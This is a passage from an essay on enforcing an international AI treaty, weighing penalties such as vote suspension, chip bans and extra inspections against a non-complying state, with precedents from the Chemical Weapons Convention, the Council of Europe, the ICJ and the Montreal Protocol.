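Most of these difficulties arise because governments have to improvise after a defeat. An AI treaty could instead list what happens if a state misses the deadline for complying, as WTO rules do for retaliation. The possible penalties differ a lot in what they take from B:

| Penalty | Effect on B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of voting rights | B cannot help to set new limits or choose officials | Matters little if B no longer cares about the treaty |
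| No new chips | B's computing grows more slowly | Leaves the chips that B already has |
| No shared models or research | B loses a benefit of membership | Weak if B is ahead of the others |
| More inspections | B finds it harder to start another run | B can refuse to admit the inspectors |

States have used the first of these. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons. Syria remained a member, but the suspension did not make it disclose its whole programme. Suspension worked even less well with Russia. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegates' voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017 and hinted that it might leave. In 2019 the assembly restored the rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

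A chip ban would hurt more, but slowly. If B already has 20,000 chips, it could reach the cap about 250 times a year without buying more. The ban would matter mainly as those chips became outdated and B's rivals bought better ones. It would also work only against a state that imports its chips. American companies design most of the leading chips, so a ban would be difficult to enforce against the United States, and China has spent heavily on making its own.

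As with WTO retaliation, the penalties should start unless every other party votes to stop them. Otherwise, an ally of B could block them, as the United States blocked Security Council action in 1986.

The serious objection is that penalties would drive B out of the treaty. Governments have withdrawn after past losses. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction during the *Nicaragua* case. In 2005 it left a protocol that had let Mexico sue it over prisoners on death row. Japan lost a case about Antarctic whaling in 2014 and left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. China and Russia have stayed in UNCLOS despite their defeats, but UNCLOS imposed no automatic penalty on them, so their example doesn't show what a state would do if it faced one.

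Whether B leaves would depend on what it could get outside the treaty. If it could buy chips again on the day its withdrawal took effect, a chip ban would encourage it to leave. The parties could remove that incentive by refusing to sell advanced chips to any state outside the treaty. B would then gain no chips by leaving, unless a major supplier had also stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricts trade with non-members.

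Harsh penalties could still keep a great power from signing the treaty. A milder version might be easier to accept, in which B would lose its vote and access to new chips in stages, and regain both as soon as it let inspectors in and put the model under seal. B could then end the penalties without admitting that it had broken the treaty, much as Russia paid the Netherlands without accepting the award.
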